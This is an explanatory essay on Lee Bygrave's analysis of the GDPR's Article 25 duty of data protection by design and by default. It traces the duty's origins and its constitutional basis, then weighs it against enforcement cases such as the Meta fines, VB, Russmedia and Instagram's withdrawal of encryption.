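# Lee Bygrave on Data Protection by Design and Hardwiring Privacy into Technology

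## Bygrave and the idea of building privacy into technology

Data protection by design is a legal duty in the European Union to build the protection of personal data into information systems from the planning stage on. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, imposes this duty. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The same article requires data protection by default, which means that unless someone changes the settings, a system may process only the data necessary for its purpose and must limit access to that data. Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, has studied whether such a duty can change how engineers build systems. He supports its aim but doubts that the duty, as drafted, will achieve it.

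The GDPR assigns its obligations by role. A controller is the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, and a company that hosts them for the hospital is a processor. The firm that wrote the record software may be neither, if it sold the product and never handles the data. The GDPR's preamble calls such firms "producers". Article 25 binds controllers directly, although a producer may have made the basic design decisions years before the hospital bought the software.

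Bygrave directs the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, according to Internet Policy Review's *Lee Andrew Bygrave* page. He has advised the European Commission and the Norwegian government, among other bodies, on technology regulation, according to the University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave* profile. He analyses design duties in three texts. "Hardwiring Privacy", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation, and Technology* (2017), covers techniques for building legal values into information systems. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, written for the Oslo Law Review, Bygrave (2017) examined the wording, origins and weaknesses of Article 25. "Security by Design: Aspirations and Realities in a Regulatory Context" examines what "by design" means when it becomes a legal requirement. The University of Oslo lists that article in the journal's 2021 volume, though it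 cites legislative proposals from 2022.

### Architecture as a form of regulation

The case for design duties starts from the observation that people can ignore a statute or contract, and that enforcement comes afterwards, if at all. The architecture of a system (its hardware, software and settings) determines what people can do in the first place. For example, a curious clerk can break a rule against reading other people's files, but an access control that opens only the clerk's own cases works even if the clerk is willing to break the rule.

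The American legal scholars Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig made this idea popular. Reidenberg named it "Lex Informatica" in a 1997 article on making information policy through technology. Lessig developed it in *Code, and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), where he calls the software engineers write "West Coast Code" and the law legislators enact "East Coast Code". Bygrave finds the same belief behind Article 25, that data protection principles will affect conduct more if they are built into the architecture than if they rely on legislation or contract alone.

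Bygrave associates two potential benefits with building privacy into technology. The first is that legal norms would apply in advance and, to some extent, automatically. For example, a database that deletes each record at the end of its retention period complies with the storage limit without anyone having to remember it. The second is that law would lag less behind technology. If privacy has a fixed place in the development process, legislators don't need to wait for every new product and then amend the rules.

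The nature of data protection law makes both promises hard to keep. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021), in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, drew on an attempt to program data protection principles into a smart product. They point out that the law seldom permits or forbids something outright. It usually allows a controller to process personal data if certain conditions hold, and whether they hold depends on the purpose, the circumstances and the risks. A program needs a definite condition, so whoever translates the rule into code has to settle in advance a balance that the law leaves open for each case. Once that choice is in the code, neither the user nor a judge can easily see or challenge it.

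Their remedy is "softcoding", which keeps thresholds and conditions separate from the program so that people can inspect and change them. It is also relevant to legal lag, since a rule deep inside a program goes out of date when the law changes, just as a statute does when technology changes.

The criticism applies more to full automation than to Bygrave's project. He uses "hardwiring" to mean embedding privacy interests in organisations as well as in technology, including in staff routines and business strategy. He credits Article 25 with at least encouraging a "mental hardwiring", a habit of keeping privacy in mind while defining what a system must do. Developing that habit does not require translating law into code.

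### From privacy-enhancing technologies to privacy by design

The older of the two policy traditions behind Article 25 centred on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), technical tools that an organisation can buy or install to protect privacy. Examples include encryption, which makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, and anonymisation, which removes the link between the data and a person.

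Bygrave notes a debate over whether the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) counts as a privacy-enhancing technology (PET). The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, developed P3P to let browsers and websites exchange their privacy preferences automatically. Bygrave refers readers to "Hardwiring Privacy" for the debate and does not set out the arguments in the article. People could disagree because his definition of a PET, a technological mechanism that promotes respect for privacy-related interests, can be read more or less broadly. A broad reading includes P3P because it helps people act on their preferences. A stricter reading would require a PET to protect data by its own operation, as encryption does, and would exclude P3P because exchanging preferences puts no technical limit on what a website then collects.

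Privacy by design is a wider idea, which Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, set out in 2009 in seven "foundational principles". She asked organisations to prevent privacy problems before they arise, make privacy the default setting and embed it in the design. She also rejected the assumption that privacy must reduce functionality, and called for security over the whole life of the data, openness about practices and respect for the user's interests. The principle on defaults has a parallel in security engineering. *“By design” principles considered harmful* gives the example of a firewall, which should block all traffic by default and admit only what the network needs.

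Privacy by design applies to the whole development process and the business around it. A company that encrypts its customer records impeccably is using a privacy-enhancing technology (PET), but it is hardly practicing privacy by design if its business plan depends on collecting everything it can about its customers.

Regulators soon adopted the idea. At their 2010 international conference, privacy and data protection commissioners unanimously passed a resolution that recognised privacy by design as "an essential component of fundamental privacy protection" and encouraged the adoption of Cavoukian's principles. The Article 29 Working Party, then the policy advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, followed this up in its statements on internet technology. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission promoted similar ideals through policy proposals and settlements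 with companies. With Article 25, the EU legislature turned what had been mostly advice into a general duty on controllers.

Despite their common origin, Bygrave advises care in treating "privacy by design" and "data protection by design" as synonyms, particularly in discussions between Europe and North America, because their levels of ambition are set differently. Article 25 takes its standard largely from the GDPR, while Cavoukian's concept is not tied to a law in this way. She presents it as going well beyond the "fair information practices" of data protection law and claims that her principles "significantly raise the bar".

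Bygrave suggests that Article 25 of the GDPR may demand about as much as Cavoukian's privacy by design, although privacy by design appears to ask for more than the law does. Cavoukian probably meant that organisations should go well beyond the practices typical of US data protection statutes, and the GDPR's norms tend to be stricter and broader than those. Article 25 might even reach further than some other North American versions of privacy by design. This comparison depends on a guess about Cavoukian's benchmark, and Bygrave words it cautiously. The difference in legal force is clear. A controller that ignores Article 25 breaks the law, whereas Cavoukian's principles bind an organisation only where a law or agreement makes them binding.

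### Design rules before the GDPR

Article 25 had no exact equivalent in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. The closest text was the Directive's recital 46, which called for technical and organisational measures both when a processing system is designed and while it operates. But the recital emphasised security, and every protective measure in the corresponding operative provision, Article 17 of the Directive, directly concerned security. Bygrave calls information security a necessary but insufficient part of data protection; a secure database, for example, can still hold far more personal data than its owner needs.

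EU rules on electronic communications were less tied to security. A 1999 directive on radio and telecommunications equipment provided for built-in safeguards for users' personal data and privacy. The preamble to the 2002 directive on privacy and electronic communications encouraged designers of networks and services to keep the personal data these systems needed to a strict minimum. However, these provisions applied to only one sector, and the passage on minimising data appeared only in the preamble.

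Among national laws, Bygrave finds the closest forerunner in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 1990, as amended. Section 3a, headed *Datenvermeidung und Datensparsamkeit* ("data avoidance and data economy"), required system design to aim at processing as little personal data as possible. It also required controllers to anonymise personal data or pseudonymise them (for example, by replacing names with codes) as far as this was reasonable in relation to the level of protection they sought. The German rule thus addressed how much personal data a system should need at all, which the Directive's security provisions did not.

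The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar view on fundamental rights grounds in *I v Finland* (2008). A woman with HIV suspected that unauthorised people had looked at her records in a public hospital. She could not establish whether they had, because the hospital's system kept no comprehensive log of who had consulted a file. Finnish law entitled patients to compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the Court unanimously held that this was not enough and found a violation of her right to respect for private life. It said the state owed her "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access" from the outset.

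The judges did not use the vocabulary of privacy by design, but Bygrave concludes that complying with the judgment requires that kind of mindset and methods, at least where the confidentiality of health data is at stake. The facts also illustrate the argument from architecture well, because the patient had a legal right but lacked the evidence to use it, since the system had no logging function.

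### The argument of "Hardwiring Privacy"

Bygrave's references to "Hardwiring Privacy" in the Oslo Law Review article outline the chapter's argument. The chapter traces how PETs and privacy by design developed and how they relate to each other, then discusses the obstacles to putting either into practice. The longest passage that Bygrave cites concerns the uncertainty over what privacy by design covers and which methods achieve it. Those pages include the dispute about P3P, which is relevant because an instruction to use privacy-enhancing tools gives a developer little guidance if specialists disagree over whether a particular tool enhances privacy at all.

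He also relies on the chapter when discussing the weak market for privacy-protecting products and the attitudes of engineers. He considers the engineering community on the whole "notoriously self-centric" and fairly resistant to values from outside technology, though he grants that engineers have sometimes acted on privacy concerns of their own accord. His remark that the legal language of Article 25 works like encryption on readers without legal training also comes from the chapter.

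These obstacles are more serious for a design duty than for an ordinary prohibition. If architecture steers conduct better than statute does, the people who design the architecture have much of the power over whether the statute succeeds. The law then has to reach them, and they need a reason to comply, some idea of what to build, and the components to build it.

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues also cite the chapter on how views of encoding law in technology differ between legal fields. It may look like a problem in copyright, where digital rights management systems can stop people from copying a work even when the law allows it, but people more often present it as a solution in privacy law. The technique is much the same in both fields, and its merit depends on whose interests the designer builds it to serve.

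Bygrave expressed the same mixture of support and doubt in later work. In the abstract of his 2022 lecture "The Design Turn in Law", published by the University of Oslo, he called design rules an "intuitively sensible response" to written law's frequent failure to take hold in practice, especially in technology development. He also warned legislators against treating them as a "silver bullet", because real design processes are complicated and the people involved often disagree or communicate badly.

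## What Article 25 requires and how strictly it binds

Article 25 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has three paragraphs. The first sets out data protection by design in a single long sentence, and the second sets out data protection by default. The third allows a controller to use an approved certification as one element in showing that it complies.

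### Who must act, and when

Both duties fall on the controller. According to Bygrave, the European Parliament wanted to bind processors as well. The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, named only controllers in their drafts, and their version prevailed. The duties still affect processors indirectly, because Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate measures. A hospital, for example, has to hold the company that hosts its records to the same standard. The preamble encourages producers but places no duty on them.

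The duty begins when the controller decides on the means of processing and lasts as long as the processing does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party, interprets this timing in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). There, "means" covers everything from a system's architecture to its layout and appearance, and the decision period includes buying software. A hospital choosing between two products is therefore already bound by the duty, even though neither product holds its data yet. Owners of systems older than the GDPR also have to review and update them.

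### The factors that qualify the duty

Under Article 25(1), a controller choosing its measures must consider the "state of the art" and what the measures would cost. It must also consider what kind of processing it plans, on what scale, in what setting and for what purposes, and how likely and how serious the risks to people's rights are.

"State of the art" refers to what is available on the market. The EDPB points to a 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which suggests a benchmark between generally accepted technical practice and current scientific research. On that view, a controller can't defend a weak measure because everyone else uses it, but it doesn't have to adopt a laboratory prototype. The benchmark changes over time, so a measure that was adequate when a system launched may later become inadequate. The benchmark also applies to organisational measures such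 as staff training.

Cost was more contentious. Bygrave reports that the Commission's and the Council's drafts let controllers consider it, but the Parliament's did not. Cost stayed in the final text, but the EDPB's guidelines give it a narrow role. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but cost is not "a ground to not implement" data protection by design, and the processing must respect the data protection principles whatever the expense. This is stricter than the wording of Article 25, which lists cost alongside risk without ranking them. The guidelines show how regulators are likely to approach a case, but they do not bind a court.

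### What the controller must do, and for which principles

The controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that implement the data protection principles effectively, and must build the necessary safeguards into the processing. Article 25 gives one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, and one example of a principle, data minimisation. The EDPB counts anything from advanced technology to basic staff training as a measure. It does not think Article 25 requires any specific measure, but it expects each one to work and the controller to be able to show that it does. A controller might do this by tracking the number of complaints or the time it takes to answer people who ask for their data.

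The principles are mainly those in Article 5 of the GDPR. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. The controller must collect data for specified purposes, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate, delete or anonymise them when the purpose no longer requires them, and protect them from loss and unauthorised use. It must also be able to show that it complies with these principles, which the GDPR calls accountability.

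Several other provisions depend on Article 25, and Bygrave finds it unhelpful that the article does not mention them:

- **Impact assessments.** Article 35 requires a controller to assess the effects of processing that is likely to create a high risk. The findings largely determine which measures Article 25(1) calls for. However, Article 25 itself has no high-risk threshold, so a shop with a modest customer list also owes the duty.
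- **Fines.** Under Article 83(2)(d), an authority deciding on a fine must consider how responsible the controller was in light of the measures it took under Article 25. Good design can thus reduce a fine for some other breach.
- **Breach notices.** Article 34 normally requires a controller to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk. It may not have to if it had protected the data appropriately, for example by encryption.
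- **Reuse of data.** Under Article 6(4)(e), safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation count in favour of a controller that wants to use data for a new purpose.

### By design and by default

Data protection by default is narrower than data protection by design. It limits how much data a controller collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. Bygrave sums this up as keeping data "lean and locked up". Data protection by design can involve any of the principles, including fairness and accuracy, which no default setting could secure alone.

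The two duties also differ in strictness. The list of qualifying factors appears only in Article 25(1), and Bygrave concludes that the duty on defaults applies "apparently without qualification". He considers data protection by design largely a matter of process, because it governs how a controller plans and runs a system. Data protection by default is more about results. It guarantees, at least as a starting point, that a system holds little data and keeps them confidential, which goes well beyond nudging developers towards privacy.

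Bygrave sensibly hedges with "apparently". Article 25(2) also refers to "appropriate" measures, and the EDPB presents the factors in Article 25(1) as relevant to a design process that includes the default settings. The duty on defaults is strict once the purpose is fixed, but what counts as necessary depends on that purpose, and the controller chooses it. A company that defines its purpose broadly can justify collecting more by default, although it must specify the purpose in advance and have a legal basis for it.

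### The constitutional argument

Bygrave also argues for reading Article 25 strictly because data protection by design and by default may belong to the EU's constitutional law as well as its ordinary legislation. His argument involves two courts. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

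Bygrave starts from *I v. Finland* (2008), a case about a hospital patient with HIV, which the European Court of Human Rights decided under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life. He infers that the Convention effectively obliges states to ensure data protection by design and by default, at least for the confidentiality of health data.

Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, and EU law may give more protection but not less. The Charter's official explanations say that Strasbourg case law helps to determine that meaning. The Court of Justice has held that Article 7 of the Charter, on private life, corresponds to Article 8 of the Convention. If Article 8 includes a design requirement, so does Article 7.

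Bygrave extends the conclusion to Article 8 of the Charter, on the protection of personal data. The Charter's explanations trace that article partly to the same Convention right, and the Court of Justice often applies Articles 7 and 8 together. He thinks it would make little sense for a design requirement to exist under the right to privacy but not the right to data protection.

He finds support in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU's own Court of Justice annulled a directive that required telecommunications companies to retain data about their customers' communications. Bygrave reads the judgment as strongly implying that the "essence" of Article 8 of the Charter requires technical and organisational measures against abuse and unlawful access. The case concerned traffic and location data, so it supports his argument without relying on the special status of health data. In his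 later article on security by design, Bygrave adds that the Court objected to security rules that let companies consider the cost of protection. That objection is awkward for Article 25(1), which also lets controllers consider cost, although the Court was dealing with the retention of sensitive data on a vast scale.

The argument is most convincing on facts like those of *I v Finland*. The Strasbourg judges gave great weight to the sensitivity of health data, particularly HIV status, and ruled only on confidentiality. Bygrave would extend the judgment to other sensitive data, to ordinary data whose use could easily lead to unfair discrimination, and to aims such as data minimisation. He acknowledges that Strasbourg rulings do not formally bind the Court of Justice, which follows them inconsistently and increasingly relies on its own precedents. *Digital Rights Ireland* only partly makes up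 for this, because the passages he cites are about security and give little support to a constitutional duty to collect less data.

Bygrave says that if the argument holds, it "may have repercussions" for how stringently courts and authorities apply Article 25. A court would have a reason to choose the more protective of two plausible readings, and a controller would find it harder to argue that a measure is too expensive. He also relies on the argument when he treats data protection by default as a guarantee of results.

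### Best effort or guaranteed result

Lawyers distinguish duties of means, such as a doctor's usual duty to treat a patient carefully, from duties of result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. In *I v Finland* the European Court of Human Rights seemed to demand a result, since it called for protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access".

In his later article, Bygrave considers that phrase too forceful and misleading. The judges called it decisive that the hospital had broken Finnish law, which required appropriate security, not perfect security. The safeguard at the centre of the case was a log, which discourages snooping but can't prevent it. He concludes that the judgment requires the best reasonable effort. He takes a similar view of Article 32, the GDPR's separate duty to keep processing secure, whose wording closely resembles that of Article 25(1).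 It is a duty of means, so a security breach does not in itself prove that the controller broke the law. Bygrave still places security by design within the EU's constitutional framework for personal data, but he now argues for a lower standard on that basis.

The Court of Justice has since confirmed his reading of Article 32. *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, case C-340/21, was its first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024). In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

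The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a successful attack does not by itself show that a controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. Requiring a controller to show that its measures were appropriate would also make no sense if the controller had to prevent every breach.

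The duty is still demanding. A national court must identify the risks in the particular case and check whether the controller's measures matched them. It must examine how the controller applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not just what the controller intended. The controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, and the court can't automatically treat an expert's report as settling the question.

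The rule on proof would have helped the patient in *I v Finland*, who lost in the Finnish courts for lack of evidence. The appeal court also ordered her to pay over €5,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Under the GDPR, she would still have had to show that the hospital's failure caused her harm.

In *VB*, the Court interpreted Articles 24 and 32, and it dealt with Article 25 later, in *Russmedia*. The reasoning in *VB* still fits data protection by design well, since Article 25(1) relies on the same factors and accountability applies to every principle in Article 5. It fits data protection by default less well, because Article 25(2) does not list those factors. A system that collects unnecessary data by default seems to breach Article 25(2) however hard the controller tried, although a leak from a system with sound default settings would not prove a breach.

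### A hospital records system

The facts of *I v Finland* show how the two duties would work together. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts, the patient was also a nurse in the hospital's eye clinic. In early 1992 all hospital staff could consult the patient register, which showed diagnoses and treating doctors. The system recorded only the five most recent consultations of a file, by department, not by person, and deleted this record when the file returned to the archives. After she voiced her suspicions in 1992, the hospital limited access to the treating clinic's staff and registered her under a false name. It did not make individual users traceable until March 1998.

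If a hospital introduced such a system today, data protection by default would require something like the 1992 restriction from the first day. A new staff account would open only the records its user needs for work. Article 25(2)'s general limit on accessibility is enough to require this. Its ban on making data accessible by default to an "indefinite number" of people probably adds little here, because a hospital's staff is a large but definite group. Article 25(2) would also require a registration form without unnecessary questions and a routine that deletes or anonymises records when the hospital no longer needs them.

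The 1998 log is mainly a measure of data protection by design, since it helps secure confidentiality and accountability. Article 32 would also be a reason to keep it. A hospital processing health data on a large scale would first have to carry out an impact assessment, which would probably lead to further measures, such as regular checks of the log, because a log that nobody reads does little to deter misuse by staff. The hospital would also need to train its staff and could pseudonymise the records it uses for statistics.

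Finland's government argued that the hospital could not have verified every request in advance, because doctors often need records urgently. The EDPB says that access limits must still leave data available to those who need it in critical situations. One solution is an emergency override. A doctor from another clinic can open the record immediately but must enter a reason, and the system notifies a reviewer.

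Article 25 leaves the hospital to decide whether access should follow the clinic, the ward or the individual clinician, whether staff in an eye clinic need to see an HIV diagnosis, and how long to keep the log. The patient began to suspect her colleagues in early 1992 and complained to the authorities in November 1996, so a log that the hospital erased after a year would have been useless to her. But the log also contains personal data about staff and patients, and the hospital may not keep it longer than necessary. After *VB*, a hospital that suffers a breach may have to justify such choices in court, so it has good reason to record its reasoning when it makes them.

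## Vague wording, weak incentives and the record of enforcement

Bygrave published his analysis of Article 25 in August 2017, nine months before the GDPR applied, so his criticisms were partly predictions. He expected the article's vague wording to make heavy sanctions difficult to impose, and its legal language to put off the engineers whose work the law aims to change. He also expected controllers to find few privacy-protecting products to buy, because the market for them was weak and powerful interests opposed them. Each claim can now be checked against later events, though not always conclusively.

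### Whether a vague duty can support heavy fines

An authority that wants to fine a controller heavily has to show that the controller fell below a standard, and Article 25(1) does not clearly define one. It describes a process that depends on a list of circumstances, and it leaves the choice of measures to the controller. There was also little authoritative guidance in 2017. Bygrave concluded that "stiff sanctions" for breaching Article 25(1) would not be easy to impose, so the law would have to rely on other incentives. He found that it offers few of these and that they are indirect, such as a lower fine for some other breach.

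The American law professor Ari Ezra Waldman (2019) was harsher. In *Privacy's Law of Design*, he called the uncertainty "fatal" to privacy by design as a legal mandate, because regulators can't enforce a duty they don't understand and companies can't comply with it. He also expected companies to define the duty in ways that suit their profits before any court rules on it. As a remedy, he proposed borrowing from products liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for the harm their defective designs cause. One of its tests is whether a reasonable alternative design was available.

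In a critical 2014 comment on the provision that became Article 25, Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued that its real value lay in making controllers keep privacy in mind whenever they define what a system must do. Bygrave partly agrees. He considers it unreasonable to expect detailed engineering guidance from Article 25 and calls the article a "weighty conversation-starter" between regulators and engineers, but he still counts its lack of clarity and weak incentives as flaws. If Koops and Leenes are right, the number and size of fines would not prove whether the article had worked.

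In *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) reviewed enforcement of Article 25 for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. They found more than 150 decisions by European data protection authorities that mention the article. From these and from court rulings, they selected the 92 cases they considered most important (82 authority decisions and 10 court rulings), all from before March 2023. Because of this selection, their study is better evidence of what authorities can do than of how often they do it.

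Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued the two largest fines, both against Meta. In September 2022 it fined the company €405 million over Instagram. Children could switch to business accounts, which for a time had to display their contact details, and new accounts were public by default. The Commission objected that Meta's safeguards mostly dealt with problems after they arose. It attributed €75 million of the fine to breaches of Article 25.

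The second case, two months later, is a more direct test of Bygrave's prediction that Article 25(1) would be hard to enforce. Facebook let people find their contacts by entering a phone number or email address. Outsiders abused this tool to match numbers and addresses to profiles, and data on 533 million users appeared online. Meta replied that it limited the rate of searches and had a team working against such "scraping", which it called industry best practice. The Commission pointed to measures Meta could have taken, such as detecting automated searches and returning several near matches instead of the exact profile. It fined Meta €265 million, including €150 million for breaching Article 25(1).

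That fine is strong evidence against the prediction in its general form. The Commission dealt with the vague wording by comparing Meta's design with feasible alternatives, an approach in line with Waldman's analogy with products liability. Waldman feared that industry practice would settle what was appropriate, but the Commission refused to let it.

The fines are unevenly spread, however. The national totals in the study add up to about €772 million, including the parts of fines imposed for breaches of other provisions, and the two Meta cases account for €670 million of that. Twelve Polish decisions produced less than €2.5 million and twelve Finnish ones €733,000. Many of the controllers were small or public bodies. A Polish district court, for example, paid about €2,150 after a probation officer lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people. A small fine may therefore reflect a modest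 case, and the figures don't show how many authorities avoided a larger one because the wording was too vague.

### What regulators disagree about

Article 25's vague wording has caused more trouble in cases where nothing has yet gone wrong. Austria's authority declined to act on a man's complaint that a public repository left his data exposed, because he could not show that anyone had improperly accessed the data. Finland's authority considered it unlawful for a company to ask clients for health data, as it planned to do, but issued only a warning because the company had not collected any. Belgium's authority took a broader view, holding that Article 25 could apply even without any processing of personal data. That case concerned a government website that required a Microsoft account for reading tax documents.

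This disagreement matters because Article 25 is supposed to influence decisions before a system operates. If an authority waits for a breach, the duty mainly serves to increase the penalty afterwards. Individual authorities also do not always follow their own approach. Michelakaki and Barros Vale compared five cases on the unlawful use of personal data for elections and found that the Belgian authority applied Article 25 in only one.

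They also found most authorities reluctant to specify which measure would have been appropriate. When Italy's authority examined TikTok's age checks in 2021, it rejected both self-declared ages and the monitoring of users' behaviour as ways to keep out young children. It ordered TikTok to introduce suitable barriers but did not say what kind of check would be good enough. Authorities have been more specific about familiar techniques. The Italian authority fined Bologna's airport €40,000 for storing whistleblowers' data without encryption and rejected the airport's argument that encryption would cost too much.

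Bygrave's complaint about guidance has therefore held up better than his doubts about sanctions. A company can learn a good deal from these decisions about what failed, but less about what would comply. Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that Article 25 is "capable of real bite". That is a fair judgment of the authorities' powers, but it does not mean developers can predict when the authorities will use those powers.

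### When one safeguard defeats another

Regulators have good reason to be careful about prescribing measures, because a design can serve one aim of data protection at the expense of another. Veale, Binns and Ausloos examine this problem in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*.

A company that runs a voice assistant might protect its customers by filing their recordings under random codes and destroying the list that connects codes to accounts. An employee who browsed the recordings, or a thief who stole them, would then find it harder to work out who is speaking. But if a customer asked the company to copy or delete her recordings, it could no longer find them. Someone who knows her voice might still recognise her, and she could no longer reduce that risk by having the recordings deleted.

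The company could cite pseudonymisation, the only measure Article 25(1) names, and the customer could cite the same paragraph's requirement to protect her rights. The text does not rank these aims. A regulator could ask the company to keep the list in a separate, well-guarded system, but that would preserve a way to identify every customer. A set of approved techniques would not resolve such a conflict, but requiring companies to record and justify their choice would at least make it visible.

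### Russmedia

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) made the requirements of Article 25 much more definite in *Russmedia*, case C-492/23. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second court reversed that decision, and a third asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

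The Court held that Russmedia and the person who placed the advertisement were joint controllers of the personal data in it. Russmedia influenced how, where and for how long advertisements appeared on its marketplace, and it reserved the right in its terms of use to copy and distribute them. It therefore had its own duties under Articles 24 and 25, beginning when it designed the service.

The Court then set out what those duties involve if an operator knows, or ought to know, that users are liable to post sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life. Before publication, the operator must:

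- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- check whether the advertiser is the person the data concern;
- if not, refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies.

Removing the advertisement quickly was not enough, and Russmedia could not rely on the EU rules that exempt hosting services from liability for content they don't know to be illegal. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) describes the ruling as controversial because platforms can no longer confidently rely on those rules in cases that involve data protection.

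*Russmedia* is the best legal evidence against Waldman's claim that a design duty fails if it is uncertain. The judges derived specific functions from the general wording of Article 25 and other provisions. They also rejected the idea that the duty starts only when harm occurs, describing it as "specifically intended to prevent such breaches". That supports the authorities that apply Article 25 preventively, although the case arose after publication.

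But the Court could rely on a much clearer rule. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data unless a listed exception applies, so the judges could work out what checks were needed to enforce that prohibition. A principle such as fairness offers no comparable starting point. The judgment also specifies what the checks must achieve but not which technology to use. A marketplace still has to work out how to recognise sensitive data among thousands of advertisements and how much proof of identity to demand.

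The checks also create a conflict of the kind that concerns Veale and colleagues. To protect people from false advertisements, a marketplace has to collect and verify the identities of advertisers who might otherwise have remained anonymous. The Court considered the risk to victims serious enough to justify collecting this additional personal data, but the operator will have to limit and secure it.

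### Whether the law reaches engineers

Fines and judgments reach a company's lawyers and managers first, but engineers make many of the decisions that Article 25 covers. Bygrave compares the article's legal language to encryption and thinks it hinders the "regulatory conversation" between the authorities and the people who build systems. He also considers engineers fairly resistant to outside values, so he expected an unreadable text to do little to win them over.

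Bygrave refers to "considerable evidence" that engineers fall far short of embracing the ideals of Article 25 as fully as it requires. Such evidence would support his view of the profession, but it would not show that legal language is the cause. An engineer who regards privacy as the legal department's job might do so even if the law were clearly written. Waldman cites surveys in which many organisations said that the GDPR confused them, but those date from 2017 and concern the regulation as a whole.

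Since then, engineers have gained sources of guidance beyond Article 25 itself. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the French, Norwegian and Catalan authorities have published guidance for software developers. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization adopted a standard with 30 requirements for privacy by design in consumer products and services. The standard gives development teams something closer to a specification, although meeting it does not establish compliance with the GDPR. These developments fit Bygrave's view that detailed guidance had to come from outside the article.

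Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, distinguish two ways of complying with Article 25. A company can adopt procedural solutions, which they associate with "business as usual", or change the architecture of its systems. Their central objection, in Rubinstein's summary, is that the article is "misaligned with privacy engineering methods and practices". If they are right, stating the same duty in plain language would still leave engineers without a good way to carry it out.

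Some enforcement decisions support this worry. Hungary's authority fined a company about €2,860 because it had no internal rules on handling employees' email accounts and computers while they were away. Article 25 covers organisational measures, so this was a legitimate use of it, but a company could correct the fault without changing any software.

There is little evidence on whether the newer guidance has changed what engineers do, so Bygrave's claim about communication remains plausible but largely untested. Britain's data protection authority audited 11 trusts that run groups of schools and found that 72 percent had not documented their measures for data minimisation and pseudonymisation, and 54 percent had not made privacy part of how they managed projects and risks. This suggests that the habit of mind Koops and Leenes hoped for was far from universal, but the sample is tiny and the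 trusts are more likely to buy software than to write it.

### Opposing interests and Instagram's encryption

Bygrave also doubted that controllers could buy the technology they need to comply with Article 25. In his analysis, the article assumes or tries to create a market in which controllers, instead of consumers, pay for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). He saw no flourishing market of this kind in 2017 and thought many controllers lacked the purchasing power to stimulate one. For example, a hospital can ask a software company for better access controls, but the company may have little reason to redesign its product for one customer.

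The European Parliament wanted to make data protection by design a prerequisite in public tenders, which would have rewarded suppliers that offered it. The final preamble says only that public buyers should take the principle into consideration, and Bygrave finds it unclear how much weight they should give it.

He also expected the interests of powerful companies and governments to be an obstacle. Many businesses earn money from data that strong privacy technology would keep from them, and law enforcement agencies want access to the content of encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company carrying the messages, from reading it. Meta's decision to remove this encryption from Instagram's direct messages is a recent test of Bygrave's claim.

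According to *Instagram's Encryption U-Turn* (Davis, 2026), Meta introduced optional encryption on Instagram in some regions in December 2023, and users had to find it and switch it on separately for each conversation. On 13 March 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw the option on 8 May. It said that few people had used it and suggested that users move to WhatsApp, another of its services.

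Low use is weak evidence of low demand when people have to find a setting and turn it on again for every conversation. Davis thinks Meta never made encryption the default mainly for commercial and operational reasons. Instagram's advertising and recommendation systems benefit from access to data, and its systems for detecting harmful material scan messages on the company's servers. Governments were also pressing platforms to protect children. This interpretation closely matches the combination of business and state interests that Bygrave described.

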